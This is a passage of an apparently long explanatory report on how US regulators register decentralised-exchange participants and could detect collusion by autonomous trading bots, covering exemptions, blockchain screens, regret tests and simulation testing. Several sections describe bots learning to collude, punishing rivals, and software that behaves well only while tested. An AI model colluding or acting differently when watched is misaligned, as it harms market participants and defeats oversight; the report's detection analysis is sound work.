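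The SEC's examiners dropped the separate section on crypto from their published priorities for fiscal year 2026, but kept artificial intelligence and trading algorithms. Examiners inspect registered firms, so their reviews won't cover an unregistered deployer whose bot trades directly with a liquidity pool.

Both agencies have also lost staff. SEC chairman Paul Atkins told Congress in 2025 that the agency had about 4,200 employees, roughly 15% fewer than at the start of that fiscal year. The CFTC shrank from about 700 employees to about 550 over fiscal year 2025, according to its inspector general. The CFTC's ban on price manipulation suits a case like Eisenberg's better than the wire fraud law does, but its staff must also oversee the country's futures and swaps markets.

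## Who in a decentralised system must register with the SEC or CFTC?

Most people who run or use a decentralised exchange don't have to register with either agency. The duty to register depends on what someone does, such as running a marketplace, handling other people's orders or trading securities as a business. A handful of companies do these things on an ordinary exchange, but on a decentralised one, programmers, depositors, validators and website owners each do part of the work, and software does the rest. Until 2024, the agencies tried to fit some of these people into existing categories, but in 2026 they mostly granted relief instead.

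### Seven candidates for registration

The SEC registers exchanges, which bring together buyers and sellers of securities; brokers, which trade for customers; and dealers, which trade for themselves as a regular business. The CFTC registers futures exchanges and swap platforms. It also registers futures commission merchants, which take customers' orders and hold their money, and introducing brokers, which find customers or take orders but don't hold customers' money.

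| Participant | Category that might fit | Why it often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a smart contract | Exchange | May have no control over the contract after publishing it |
| Front-end operator | Broker or introducing broker | May never hold customers' money or carry out their trades |
| Token-holder organisation | Exchange or futures commission merchant | May have no office, managers or list of members |
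| Liquidity provider | Dealer | Depositing one's own assets may not amount to a dealing business |
| Searcher | Dealer | Trades for itself and has no customers |
| Validator | Exchange or clearing agency | Maintains a whole blockchain rather than a market |
| Agent deployer | Dealer, or adviser if the agent trades other people's money | Trading one's own money usually requires no registration |

Regulators can most easily reach a programmer who keeps running the business. In 2018, the SEC held Zachary Coburn responsible for EtherDelta, an unregistered exchange. He had written its smart contract and also ran the website where people traded, and he settled for about $388,000. A programmer who publishes a contract and then leaves is harder to reach. In a 2023 proposal, the SEC considered whether the various people behind a decentralised exchange could together be the "group of persons" in the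 legal definition of an exchange. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

Searchers and validators fit the categories even less well. A searcher's bot may make thousands of trades a day, but it offers no service to the people it trades against. If it trades only ETH, the SEC's dealer category doesn't apply, and the CFTC has no equivalent category for spot trading. A validator processes loans, payments and games along with trades, usually without knowing who sent them.

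People who deploy agents to trade their own money are in much the same position as any other private trader. In 2015 the CFTC proposed registering some firms that used automated trading on futures exchanges, but it dropped the plan in 2020. Someone whose agent trades securities for clients may need to register as an investment adviser. If the agent trades derivatives for clients, the CFTC's categories for advisers and fund operators may apply, although ordinary spot purchases of ETH don't trigger them. The three projects that Yu and colleagues found trading pooled funds are therefore more likely to need to register than a person running one bot.

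If two colluding bots trade their deployers' own ETH in a pool that no company runs, neither deployer has to register, and perhaps nobody else involved does either.

### Can a group of token holders be a firm?

The CFTC's case against Ooki DAO tested whether a company could escape registration by handing its business to its users. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes decisions by a vote of its token holders. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a company whose software let people trade crypto with borrowed money. In August 2021, they transferred control of the software to a DAO that later became Ooki DAO. Kistner had told its members that the transfer would leave the founders unable to comply if regulators asked them to.

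In September 2022, the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO. The DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver the papers, so the agency submitted them through the help chat on Ooki's website and posted a notice in its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this form of delivery after the CFTC also served the two founders, who held tokens. He ruled that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, the same legal form as many clubs.

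In June 2023, a judge entered a default judgment against Ooki because nobody came to court to defend it. He found that Ooki had offered leveraged trades outside a registered exchange, acted as an unregistered futures commission merchant and failed to set up a programme to identify its customers. He fined it $643,542 and ordered it to take down its website.

The judgment confirms that a DAO can be required to register, but it's a weak precedent because no one argued the other side. It also leaves open who belongs to a DAO. In the settlement with the founders, the CFTC had counted everyone who voted with their tokens as a member, and members of an unincorporated association can be personally liable for its debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this test had no basis in law and would discourage people from voting. The test would not have counted a large holder who profited from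 the business but never voted as a member.

### The companies behind the code

In September 2023, the CFTC settled with three companies that had each built DeFi software and still had a business around it:

- **Opyn** paid $250,000. It offered a contract whose value followed the square of the price of ETH, so a 10% rise in ETH made it worth about 21% more. Opyn blocked internet addresses in the United States, but the CFTC considered this inadequate.
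- **ZeroEx** paid $200,000. It ran a front end where people could trade other firms' tokens, including some that gave roughly double exposure to ETH or bitcoin.
- **Deridex** paid $100,000. It offered perpetual contracts, which work like futures but never expire.

The CFTC accused all three of offering leveraged trades to retail customers outside a registered exchange. It also accused Opyn and Deridex of running unregistered swap platforms, acting as unregistered futures commission merchants and failing to identify customers. A year later, Uniswap Labs, which developed the largest decentralised exchange, paid $175,000 over leveraged tokens available through its front end.

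The ZeroEx and Uniswap orders went furthest, because they penalised companies over leveraged tokens that other firms had created. Under that approach, almost any company with a popular front end risked a penalty unless it checked every token people could trade there. But all four cases depended on finding a company. If an anonymous programmer had released the same software for free, the CFTC would have had no one to settle with.

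### When does trading for oneself become dealing?

The SEC tried to bring in more firms that trade for themselves by changing the meaning of "dealer". US law exempts people who buy and sell securities for their own account but not as part of a regular business. Under a rule that the SEC adopted in February 2024, a firm would have counted as a dealer in either of two situations:

1. It regularly showed interest in both buying and selling the same security at or near the best available prices.
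2. It earned its revenue mainly from the spread between buying and selling prices, or from payments that trading venues offer for supplying liquidity.

The SEC refused to exempt DeFi from the rule. A large depositor in a pool of tokenised shares might have met the second test, since such depositors make money from trading fees and token rewards. Small depositors would have been exempt because the rule exempted anyone with less than $50 million in assets.

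Hedge funds and crypto trade groups sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in November 2024. He ruled that the SEC had exceeded its authority by all but erasing the distinction between dealers, who serve customers, and traders, who don't. The SEC dropped its appeals in early 2025, which left it with the older approach of weighing all the circumstances of a firm's business. Under that approach, a market maker's software can post prices all day and learn to keep spreads wide, as Colliard and colleagues' bots did, and its owner still has a reasonable argument for staying unregistered.

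### Wallets that lead to registered firms

Front ends are the most practical place to impose duties, because a person or company has to maintain them and often charges for their use. But showing prices and passing on a customer's own instructions may not be enough to make someone a broker. In March 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed the SEC's claim that Coinbase had acted as an unregistered broker by offering its wallet app. The app gave users access to decentralised exchanges and let them keep control of their own assets.

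Two years later, in March 2026, the CFTC's staff moved in the same direction by giving a no-action letter to Phantom, whose wallet software lets people hold crypto themselves (CFTC, 2026). A no-action letter is a promise by staff not to recommend enforcement, and it doesn't change the law. Phantom's letter excuses it from registering as an introducing broker and certain employees from registering individually (Cooley, *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Self-Custodial Crypto-Wallet Application*, 2026).

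CFTC staff had given similar letters to passive technology vendors since 2002, according to Katten's *Technology Service Vendors*. Manatt's *The CFTC Just Drew a Line Between Wallets and Brokers* says that the new letter lets Phantom introduce users to particular trading firms, take a share of the revenue from their trades and charge users a fee per transaction, all of which the earlier letters prohibited. In return, Phantom must meet ten conditions. TradeInformer reports that it may not hold customers' money, take the other side of a trade, give investment advice or help to clear trades.

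On 17 September 2026, CFTC staff extended this approach to all software providers that meet the conditions, including those outside crypto (Mondaq's *SEC Innovation Exemption*). SEC staff had issued their own statement in April on when providers of such interfaces need to register as brokers. The law firm Fenwick describes the Phantom relief as interim because formal CFTC rules could replace it.

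The loss of information is limited because Phantom's letter covers only trades that go through registered brokers and exchanges, which must still identify the customer and keep records. The letter does not protect a front end like Deridex's, which serves an unregistered derivatives platform.

The relief also fits autonomous trading agents poorly. It protects software that "passively enables" trading, according to a law firm's summary republished on Mondaq. A wallet that sends a user's own order to an exchange is passive. If the wallet includes a language model that picks the trades, its provider is arguably giving investment advice, which the Phantom letter forbids. A provider might avoid this by letting users connect an agent from another supplier, who might then have to register as an adviser.

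### Tokenised shares under the Innovation Exemption

The SEC granted its main relief, the Innovation Exemption, on the same day as the wider software letter. It lets automated market makers trade tokenised versions of US-listed shares for five years, until 17 September 2031, without registering as exchanges. Existing rules are designed for exchanges with order books. One of them restricts trading at a worse price than another exchange is quoting, but a liquidity pool has no quotes in the usual sense.

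The SEC (2026) calls the new marketplaces tokenized securities venues. Each must use public smart contracts that outsiders can audit, on a blockchain open to anyone, but must set standards for who can trade. The tokens must carry the same rights as ordinary shares, including votes and dividends, and trading must stop whenever the main exchange halts trading in the underlying stock. If someone unconnected with a company tokenises its shares, the company has 30 days to object and keep them off the venue.

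The order also limits how much each venue can trade, according to the summary on Mondaq:

| | Large companies and some funds | Other listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stocks | 75 | 250 |
| Limit as a share of the stock's average daily volume | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Example: normal daily volume | 40 million shares | 2 million shares |
| Example: limit for the venue | 100,000 shares | 50,000 shares |

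A venue must add its affiliates' trading to its own, so an owner can't avoid the limit by opening several venues. Repeated breaches lead to a three-month pause in trading the stock. These limits cap the damage that a manipulator or a group of colluding bots could do on one venue, but they also keep the market small, and prices are easier to move in a small pool.

The data duties go beyond what most decentralised exchanges provide. The venue must publish its transaction data free of charge within ten minutes, keep extensive records and let the SEC examine them. It must also be a US person. At least 30 days before opening, it must publish a plain-English notice that explains, among other things, how it verifies participants. An investigator who sees a suspicious address can therefore ask the venue who is behind it, though the usefulness of the answer will depend partly on the admission standards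 the venue has chosen.

A second exemption covers firms that supply tokenised shares to these pools from their own capital. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) reports that, according to the order, providing liquidity doesn't by itself make a firm a dealer. The exemption is for firms that do more, such as quoting prices to customers or promising to keep a certain amount of capital in the pool. The exemption gives firms on these venues a clearer answer about dealer status than they had after the court struck down the dealer rule.

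Under the order, bans on fraud and manipulation still apply, as do the rules for brokers, custody and clearing (Legal 500's *The SEC’s Innovation Exemption* (2026)). A registered exchange must also police its members' trading, but the conditions in the SEC's announcement don't require a venue using the exemption to search for manipulation. The SEC may have to do that itself, using the evidence that the venue must keep.

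### Delivered on a blockchain, outside the regime

The CFTC's plans treat company-run and decentralised exchanges very differently. On 5 October 2026, it issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, through which an agency seeks comments before proposing any rules. The notice concerns crypto that retail customers buy with borrowed money. Under section 2(c)(2)(D) of the Commodity Exchange Act, such a sale must take place on a registered futures exchange, as if it were a futures contract. The main exception is for sales in which the buyer actually receives the commodity within 28 days.

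Suppose a customer puts up $1,000, borrows $2,000 and buys ETH worth $3,000. If a company's exchange arranges the loan and only records the ETH in the customer's account, the customer hasn't received it and the trade must take place on a registered exchange. If a smart contract sends the ETH to the customer's own wallet, the CFTC's preliminary view is that the customer has received it. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, this would be true even if the software could later sell the ETH automatically to repay the loan.

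This differs considerably from the CFTC's 2020 guidance, which said that actual delivery required the seller to give up all control over the asset. The same analysis concludes that the new view reverses the theory behind the Uniswap order and other DeFi cases. But the delivery exception can't help a platform for perpetual contracts, because traders settle them in money and nobody delivers the ETH. Deridex would still have needed to register under the new view.

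Company-run exchanges could face wider duties. In the CFTC's preliminary view, offering a retail customer a loan can bring a trade under the regime even if the customer refuses the loan and pays in full. A cash purchase on a company's exchange could therefore be regulated even though a trade made with heavy borrowing through a smart contract is not. The CFTC is considering a new type of registration for these companies, called a crypto asset market, with rules on surveillance, records and susceptibility to manipulation. Exchanges that offer no borrowing could stay out of this category.

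The notice says that on-chain trades "typically" satisfy the exception, so an unusual contract might not. The notice also preserves the CFTC's power over fraud and manipulation after delivery, as a separate summary on Mondaq notes. But the pool would have no duty to prevent such conduct or to help the CFTC find whoever was responsible. This could all change, because the public has 60 days to comment once the notice appears in the Federal Register, and the CFTC would then still have to propose rules.

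### The bill that stalled

The CLARITY Act would have given these policies a firmer basis. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to take it up, short of the 60 votes it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. The main dispute was about President Trump's crypto income rather than decentralised exchanges.

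Republicans added language on "non-decentralized finance protocols" to the Clarity Act shortly before the Senate's preliminary vote (The Block's *Clarity Act preliminary vote falls short in Senate amid ethics fight* (2026)). The term refers to projects that resemble DeFi but that a person or group still controls. The added language would have made control, rather than the use of a smart contract, an important test for regulation.

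No vote has succeeded since. MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) still described the bill as stalled on 1 December, after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Two House Democrats hoped to negotiate a new version in 2027. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, thought progress was unlikely within two years, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026).

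The bill might not have made colluding bots easier to find. The House version would have given the CFTC authority to register spot exchanges for digital commodities, but it exempted people who only publish code, provide a front end or validate transactions. The bans on fraud and manipulation would still have applied to them. The agencies have reached a similar position without Congress through exemptions and staff letters, which a future SEC or CFTC can reverse much more easily than a statute.

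### The case for the relief

The best argument for relief is that many of these people could not do what registration requires. A developer who wrote an unchangeable contract can't suspend a customer, and a validator can't keep account records for traders it has never dealt with. Imposing duties that no one can carry out would discourage people from writing software in the United States, or at least from publishing it under their own names, without producing any records.

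The Blockchain Association, an industry group, told the SEC that the components of a decentralised exchange are not intermediaries unless someone uses them to perform a regulated function. It accepts that a platform for tokenised shares could fall under exchange rules if a person operated a marketplace. SIFMA (2026), which represents banks, brokers and asset managers, similarly argues that the SEC should consider what an automated market maker does, not whether it is decentralised. But it says automated market makers do much of what regulated firms do.

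Supporters also say that blockchains supply much of the evidence regulators want. Galaxy Digital (2026), a crypto firm whose own shares have been tokenised, points out that public pools leave a trading record that regulators can audit and nobody can quietly alter. This is an advantage over a private exchange that might lose or falsify its records. The record is less helpful against collusion, because it leaves out the owners' names and failed bids.

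Relief from registration may even reduce collusion by making it easier to compete. In the earlier example, a third informed bot cut each cartel member's profit in half. Registration costs money, and an established trading firm can afford it more easily than a newcomer, so a strict dealer rule could have protected the firms most likely to collude. Relief helps only where newcomers are kept out by registration rather than by a lack of information or speed.

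### What goes missing

Without a registered broker, the largest loss is customer identification. A broker has to know who owns each account, so an investigator can find out within days whether two accounts belong to rivals, relatives or the same person. In an open pool, the investigator may have to infer this from payment patterns. Whether trades between two addresses were wash trades or ordinary business can depend on who owns the addresses.

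The lost records matter most when a bot chooses to buy less. Registered firms keep messages, customers' instructions and unfilled orders, which can show what the bot's deployer knew or wanted. A pool's records start only when a transaction reaches the blockchain, so they don't show the decision to buy less.

A decentralised system may also have nobody responsible for detecting collusion. A futures or stock exchange has staff who look for suspicious trading. They might not recognise learned collusion, but they can ask the exchange's members why two bots always reduce their orders together. A registered firm must also supervise its own trading, which might lead it to discover collusion that its bots had learned.

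Critics of relief for tokenised shares also worry about prices. Citadel Securities (2025), a large market maker, urged the SEC to identify the intermediaries in "decentralized" trading and not to grant broad exemptions. SIFMA's *Requests for Exemptive Relief from the Federal Securities Laws for Tokenized Equities* warns that investors could get worse prices on such platforms and that trades that move a share's price could be missing from the market's combined price feed. Established firms benefit from limiting new competitors, but their concern could still be right. If bots kept prices poor in an isolated pool, its customers might not see better prices elsewhere.

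The SEC Investor Advisory Committee had recommended that tokenised shares be traded with the aim of getting all investors the best terms, and that the public have a chance to comment on any exemption. The SEC put its exemption into effect immediately and asked for comments afterwards. The trading limits reduce the risk of acting so quickly.

Registration does not prevent collusion. The Nasdaq dealers who avoided odd-eighth quotes were registered, but investigators at least knew which firms to question and where to find recordings of their calls. Trading in an open ETH pool might show just as clear a pattern and leave investigators with no one to question.

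The case for relief is therefore much stronger for software authors and validators, who have no customer records to hand over, than for companies that control a contract or earn fees from a front end. The SEC's order shows that an agency can waive exchange registration and still require records, an identifiable operator and some control over who trades. In its preliminary view, the CFTC sets no similar conditions for pools that deliver crypto to a user's wallet.

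The SEC hopes to base permanent rules on what it learns from its five-year experiment. The experiment's data will come from small venues that choose their participants, prohibit lending and answer to US examiners. Bots may behave differently in open pools, where a deployer excluded or punished by the others can return a minute later under a new address.

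## How could regulators detect bot collusion on a blockchain?

Regulators could use a blockchain's public record to pick out bots that deserve investigation, but the record alone would rarely prove collusion. It leaves out the bots' owners, most losing bids and any trades on other markets. The most informative tests require a bot's private records or a working copy of it, and a regulator has to find whoever deployed it before asking for either.

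### Surveillance on ordinary exchanges

Stock and futures exchanges run software that alerts their staff to suspicious patterns, such as a trader repeatedly placing and cancelling large orders. The CFTC also receives daily reports from brokers and clearing firms on accounts with large futures positions, and it uses separate forms to identify who owns and controls those accounts. In 2025, the agency chose Nasdaq's software to replace a surveillance system from the 1990s. Markets Media's *CFTC Enhances Surveillance with Nasdaq Technology* (2025) quotes the CFTC's acting chairman as saying that the agency would have automated alerts and analysis across markets for the first time.

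This kind of alert could have caught Michael Coscia, whose large orders almost never filled. It would probably miss two bots that each buy 3,000 tokens instead of 4,000, because they cancel no orders and pay the going price.

The Consolidated Audit Trail is the most detailed record of US trading in shares and options. In 2012, the SEC told the exchanges to create this database. Exchanges and brokers report each order, change, cancellation and trade to it, and its software links these events into a history of each order. It handled 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). An investigator can use it to follow one customer's orders across several brokers and exchanges, but it doesn't show when a bot could have ordered another 1,000 shares and didn't.

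The SEC has recently cut back the database. In January 2026, it ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, and required the deletion of those already on file. A further amendment in March kept an anonymised identifier that follows each customer across the market, as Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet* explains. The amendment also allowed the deletion of most data after three years and of options market makers' quotes after six months. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so if an investigation starts late, records of the earliest trades may already be gone. Investigators may have only six months of quotes to study when checking whether options market makers have learned to keep spreads wide.

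On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to run the audit trail itself, with money from Congress, instead of leaving it to the exchanges. Firms would report substantially the same information as before, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reported that the exchanges had told the SEC in June that the system had "no realistic fallback".

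### What a public ledger leaves out

| | Consolidated Audit Trail | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades | US shares and listed options | Every trade settled on that blockchain |
| Owner | Anonymised identifier; the broker has the name | Address only |
| Unfilled orders | Yes, including changes and cancellations | Only transactions that reached a block and failed |
| Route to the market | The brokers and exchanges that handled the order | Usually missing, especially for private orders |
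| Trades elsewhere | Other US stock and options exchanges, but not futures or crypto | Nothing from other blockchains or company-run exchanges |
| How long the data last | About three years | Permanently |
| Who can read it | Authorised regulatory staff | Anyone |

The missing orders matter most for detecting a bidding ring, because a low winning bid could mean that rivals held back or that there were no rivals. Observers can record some of the other bids as they cross the network, as Daian and colleagues did. A regulator would have to do this continuously, and it would still miss orders sent privately to a builder, which it would have to request from the builder or the private service.

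A competitive bot can look like a cartel member if the blockchain doesn't record all its trades. If a bot buys 3,000 tokens on a decentralised exchange and another 1,000 on an exchange run by a company, the blockchain shows only the 3,000, so the bot may seem to be limiting its trades as a colluding bot would.

### Linking addresses to owners

Investigators can often tell that several addresses have the same owner by tracing payments. A new address needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and the owner may send it from an older address. Where the profits go can be even more revealing, because company-run exchanges typically give each customer a separate deposit address. Two bots that send money to the same deposit address probably belong to the same customer, whose name the exchange should know.

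Bots may also share unusual code or trade at the same moments, but this is weaker evidence, because customers of the same software vendor could do the same. Payment links can also mislead if a wallet service pays the first fees for thousands of unrelated users. Owners who want to hide can pass their money through a mixer, which pools many people's funds to obscure where each payment came from.

Investigators who mistake two rivals' bots for one owner's will miss any cartel between the rivals, while those who mistake one owner's two bots for rivals may see a cartel where there is only one business.

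Linking addresses to their operators can greatly change how concentrated a market appears. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied auctions in which builders bid to supply Ethereum's blocks, and traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised the Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, by 247.5%.

The index is the sum of the squared market shares. Ten independent bidders with 10% each give an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one owner controls five of them, the index rises to 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. When Xu and colleagues also grouped bidders that behaved alike, the increase in the index reached 324.5%. Grouping by behaviour is less certain, because competitors with the same information can behave alike.

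Xu and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on counting independent decision-makers, because one owner using several identities leaves the same traces in these auctions as a group of conspirators. A better count would show where collusion is easiest, but it can't establish that the firms counted are colluding.

### Statistical screens and their false alarms

A collusion screen is a statistical test that searches market data for patterns that competition rarely produces. Christie and Schultz's count of odd-eighth quotes worked as one. On a blockchain, a screen could measure the share of profit that searchers pay out, the spreads that market makers charge, or how closely two bots' bids move together.

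Screens for high prices or low payments need a reliable competitive benchmark, which is hard to find. Low payments by Ethereum's arbitrage searchers, for example, may only reflect the cost of their equipment.

Changes in a bot's behaviour can be more revealing. In the token example, a bot with no rival would buy 6,000 tokens. If one of two bots goes offline, the other should raise its order to 6,000, from 4,000 if they had been competing or from 3,000 if they had been colluding. This test works only if the remaining bot detects that its rival has gone and adapts. An over-pruning bot might keep buying 3,000.

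Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 pairs of bots, about the number of pairs among 142 bots, and 1% of the pairs collude. If the screen catches 90% of the colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 90 colluding pairs and 495 innocent ones.

| | Pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 100 | 90 |
| Not colluding | 9,900 | 495 |
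| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are right. If 0.1% of the pairs collude instead of 1%, fewer than 2% of the flags are right.

A second test with the same error rates would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. It would leave 81 colluding pairs and about 25 innocent ones, so roughly 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two tests of the same trading data will often make the same errors, because whatever made an innocent pair look suspicious in the first test is still in the data for the second.

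Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of the Ethereum auctions and found that even apparently honest pairs placed strongly correlated bids. To flag only 5% of those pairs, a screen would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. Data from a longer period would not lower the threshold, because the similarity is real and not a sampling error. They estimate that a group of five bidders with correlations around that level could cost the seller 4.6% to 10.6% of its revenue. However, if some of the pairs they treated as honest were colluding, the proper threshold would be lower.

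Bidders can cost the seller money in this way without any of them bidding less on average. Suppose two bots each bid 60 USDC half the time and 40 the other half. If they choose independently, at least one bids 60 in three auctions out of four, and the winning bid averages 55. If their bids always match, the winning bid averages 50. Each bot's bids look the same in both cases, so testing one bot at a time can't detect the difference.

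Bots that run the same language model may bid alike without any contact. In simulated auctions with 20 models, Xu and colleagues compared the part of each bid that the details of the order did not explain. The correlation in this part was about 0.05 between two copies of one model with different instructions, and almost zero between different models. A screen with a threshold of 0.50 would miss a correlation of 0.05, though a correlation that small would probably cost the seller little.

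### Did the bot pass up a better trade?

Instead of looking for similar bots, an investigator could examine one bot's record for profits that a competitor would not have given up. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test based on regret, which measures how much more a seller could have earned by changing its prices while everyone else's stayed the same. For a trading bot, the equivalent calculation is:

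regret = average of (profit from replacement order − actual profit)

The calculation uses whichever replacement rule would have earned the most. In the token example, regret is zero when both bots buy 4,000 tokens. When both buy 3,000, each could have earned $2,250 more by buying 4,500, so its regret is $2,250 per trade.

A bot can fail this test without any agreement or intent. The test could catch both bots that punish cheats and bots that over-prune, because both pass up a larger immediate profit. It also doesn't count avoided retaliation as a benefit to the deployer, because it treats the rival's order as fixed.

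The replacement rule can treat each price or order size separately, so the test, which measures what Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret, can detect regret that a weaker test would miss. In their example, a seller charges 0.30 to customers it recognises as having little to spend and 0.66, the same as its rival, to everyone else. No single price for all customers would have earned more, so the weaker test finds no regret. The stronger test does, because the seller could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

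It is hard to work out what the other orders would have earned. The original test requires software to try every possible price occasionally and log the probability of each choice. If a bot buys 4,500 tokens in only 2% of rounds, each result has to stand for 50 rounds, so a few lucky trades can distort the estimate. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price. Its test assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and a seller passes if even that figure is low.

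Part of detecting collusion is easier on an automated market maker because its formula is public, so an investigator can calculate what a larger order would have cost at the time. To assess a searcher's bid, the investigator would also need the losing bids.

A deployer could still pass the test by claiming that the bot expected a smaller profit. If the token was worth $9 more than its starting price, instead of $12, 3,000 would have been the best order against a rival that also bought 3,000. Hartline and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations of Q-learning sellers, which failed the test when the auditor had a narrow and accurate estimate of their costs but could pass when the auditor allowed for much higher costs.

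An investigator could check the $9 claim against later prices. If those prices typically differed from the token's true value by $30, it would take about 400 independent trades for the $3 gap to exceed twice its standard error. A fund might also have an innocent reason to place small orders, such as a limit on risk. The original method assumes that a seller's costs stay the same, so it would need adapting for traders whose assets constantly change value.

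A regret test can also miss bots that merely bid alike. Honest bidders make mistakes, so a practical test has to allow some regret. Xu and colleagues found in simulations that making bids more alike did not raise regret above that allowance.

### Testing a copy of the bot

Investigators who read a bot's source code may find an instruction to punish rivals, but they can tell little from a neural network's code about what the network has learned. They can instead run the bot in a simulation. Hartline and colleagues warn that simulated conditions may differ from the real market and that software can behave well only while it is being tested. They give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a test.

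The most direct check is to make one bot deviate from the suspected collusion in a simulated market and see whether its rival punishes it, as Tran and Yu did. An investigator needs a realistic simulation and both bots, including their memories and the exact versions of any language models they use. A blockchain's public state helps with the simulation, but the bots usually make their decisions on private computers.

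Commercial language models further complicate detection because they can give different answers to the same request. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies without any cheating, agents gave matching answers in 94–98% of calls on models the researchers hosted themselves, but in only 23–45% on models reached through OpenAI's service. Investigators therefore need more trials to distinguish a response to cheating from ordinary variation, although this variation does not bias the comparison.

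An investigator without copies of the bots could place an unexpected order in the live market. Price-trigger bots should respond by trading aggressively, as they did in Dou and colleagues' simulations, but over-pruning bots should not. The test would move real prices, so other traders could lose money.

### What the agencies use now

US agencies already use blockchain tracing in investigations. In 2021, for example, the SEC hired AnChain.AI, a company that analyses transactions through smart contracts. Tracing works best when investigators start from a known theft or suspicious trade. Investigators looking for learned collusion have no such starting point, and neither the SEC nor the CFTC appears to have publicly described a system that screens blockchain trades for it.

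The CFTC has ambitious plans for automation but currently uses it in few ways. FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* reports that the agency's inventory listed just three AI systems in April 2026. The agency's budget request for the following fiscal year included an extra $11 million for its data division. By October, its chairman was saying that the agency was building AI to police markets, according to Corso's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* (2026).

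The tokenised-share venues that the SEC exempted in September may be the easiest place to try a screen for collusion, because they must keep records and explain how they verify participants.

### Supervision built into the protocol

In 2019, Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed "embedded supervision", in which regulators would check compliance automatically by reading a market's ledger, so firms would not have to collect and send them reports. For example, a regulator's software could compare the loans and collateral in a lending contract and raise an alert if the collateral fell below a legal minimum. Auer stressed that this would still need the backing of courts and other institutions, and that regulators should rely on a record only once nobody could profit from reversing it.

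The idea suits rules about quantities already on the ledger. Collusion is harder to detect because much of the evidence is missing, but designers could add some of it. For instance, an order-flow auction could publish every losing bid after choosing a winner, which would show investigators whether rivals had competed.

Publishing the bids could also help a bidding ring, because members would see who had broken their agreement, which sealed bids normally hide. Giving the losing bids only to a regulator could avoid this, but someone would then have to store them securely and decide who could read them.

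### Privacy and cost

The Consolidated Audit Trail shows how expensive surveillance can become. The SEC estimated in 2016 that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was originally about $249 million, though later cuts brought the 2026 budget down to roughly $156 million, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. SIFMA complains of cost overruns and privacy risks in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Its members have a financial interest, because exchanges often pass the costs on to brokers.

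Blockchain records are easier to obtain, since anyone can copy them, but an agency would still need staff to investigate suspicious trades. If each of the 585 flagged pairs took 20 hours, the agency would spend 11,700 hours, or nearly six years of one person's time, mostly on innocent pairs. It could reduce this work by checking only the pairs with the largest estimated harm.

The privacy risk is greater than on an ordinary exchange in one respect, because anyone who learns the name behind an address can read every trade that address has ever made and follow its future trades. Deleting the name from a government database after a leak would not undo this. Linking an address to the wrong person could also expose someone who had nothing to do with the trades.

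The SEC's changes to the audit trail suggest a way to limit these risks. An agency could run its screens on addresses alone and ask for a name only when other evidence supported the suspicion. It could usually get the name from a company-run exchange that had handled the bot's money, but an owner who had never used such an exchange might remain anonymous.

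## Which new rules could hold autonomous trading agents to account?

The most practical new rules would apply to the brokers and trading venues that agents use, because those firms can find out who deployed an agent, limit its orders and keep records of what it did. The SEC and the CFTC could already require much of this. They could not easily extend these requirements to a pool that no company runs, and most of the proposals would do little about bots that trade less aggressively because of a mistake in training.

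### What officials have asked

At the CFTC's first Frontier Forum, on 28 October 2026, chairman Michael Selig said it was no longer science fiction to imagine a refrigerator that buys groceries with the proceeds of its own meme coin. A program that trades autonomously can hold cryptocurrency without a bank or broker, so it is unclear who is responsible for its trades, according to BTC-ECHO's *Vision der CFTC*. To address this, Selig suggested a "know your agent" check to establish who an agent acts for, much as banks check who their customers are. He also asked whether developers should have to register.

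CFTC chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. He did not announce a rule, but he has indicated that the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice (WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*).

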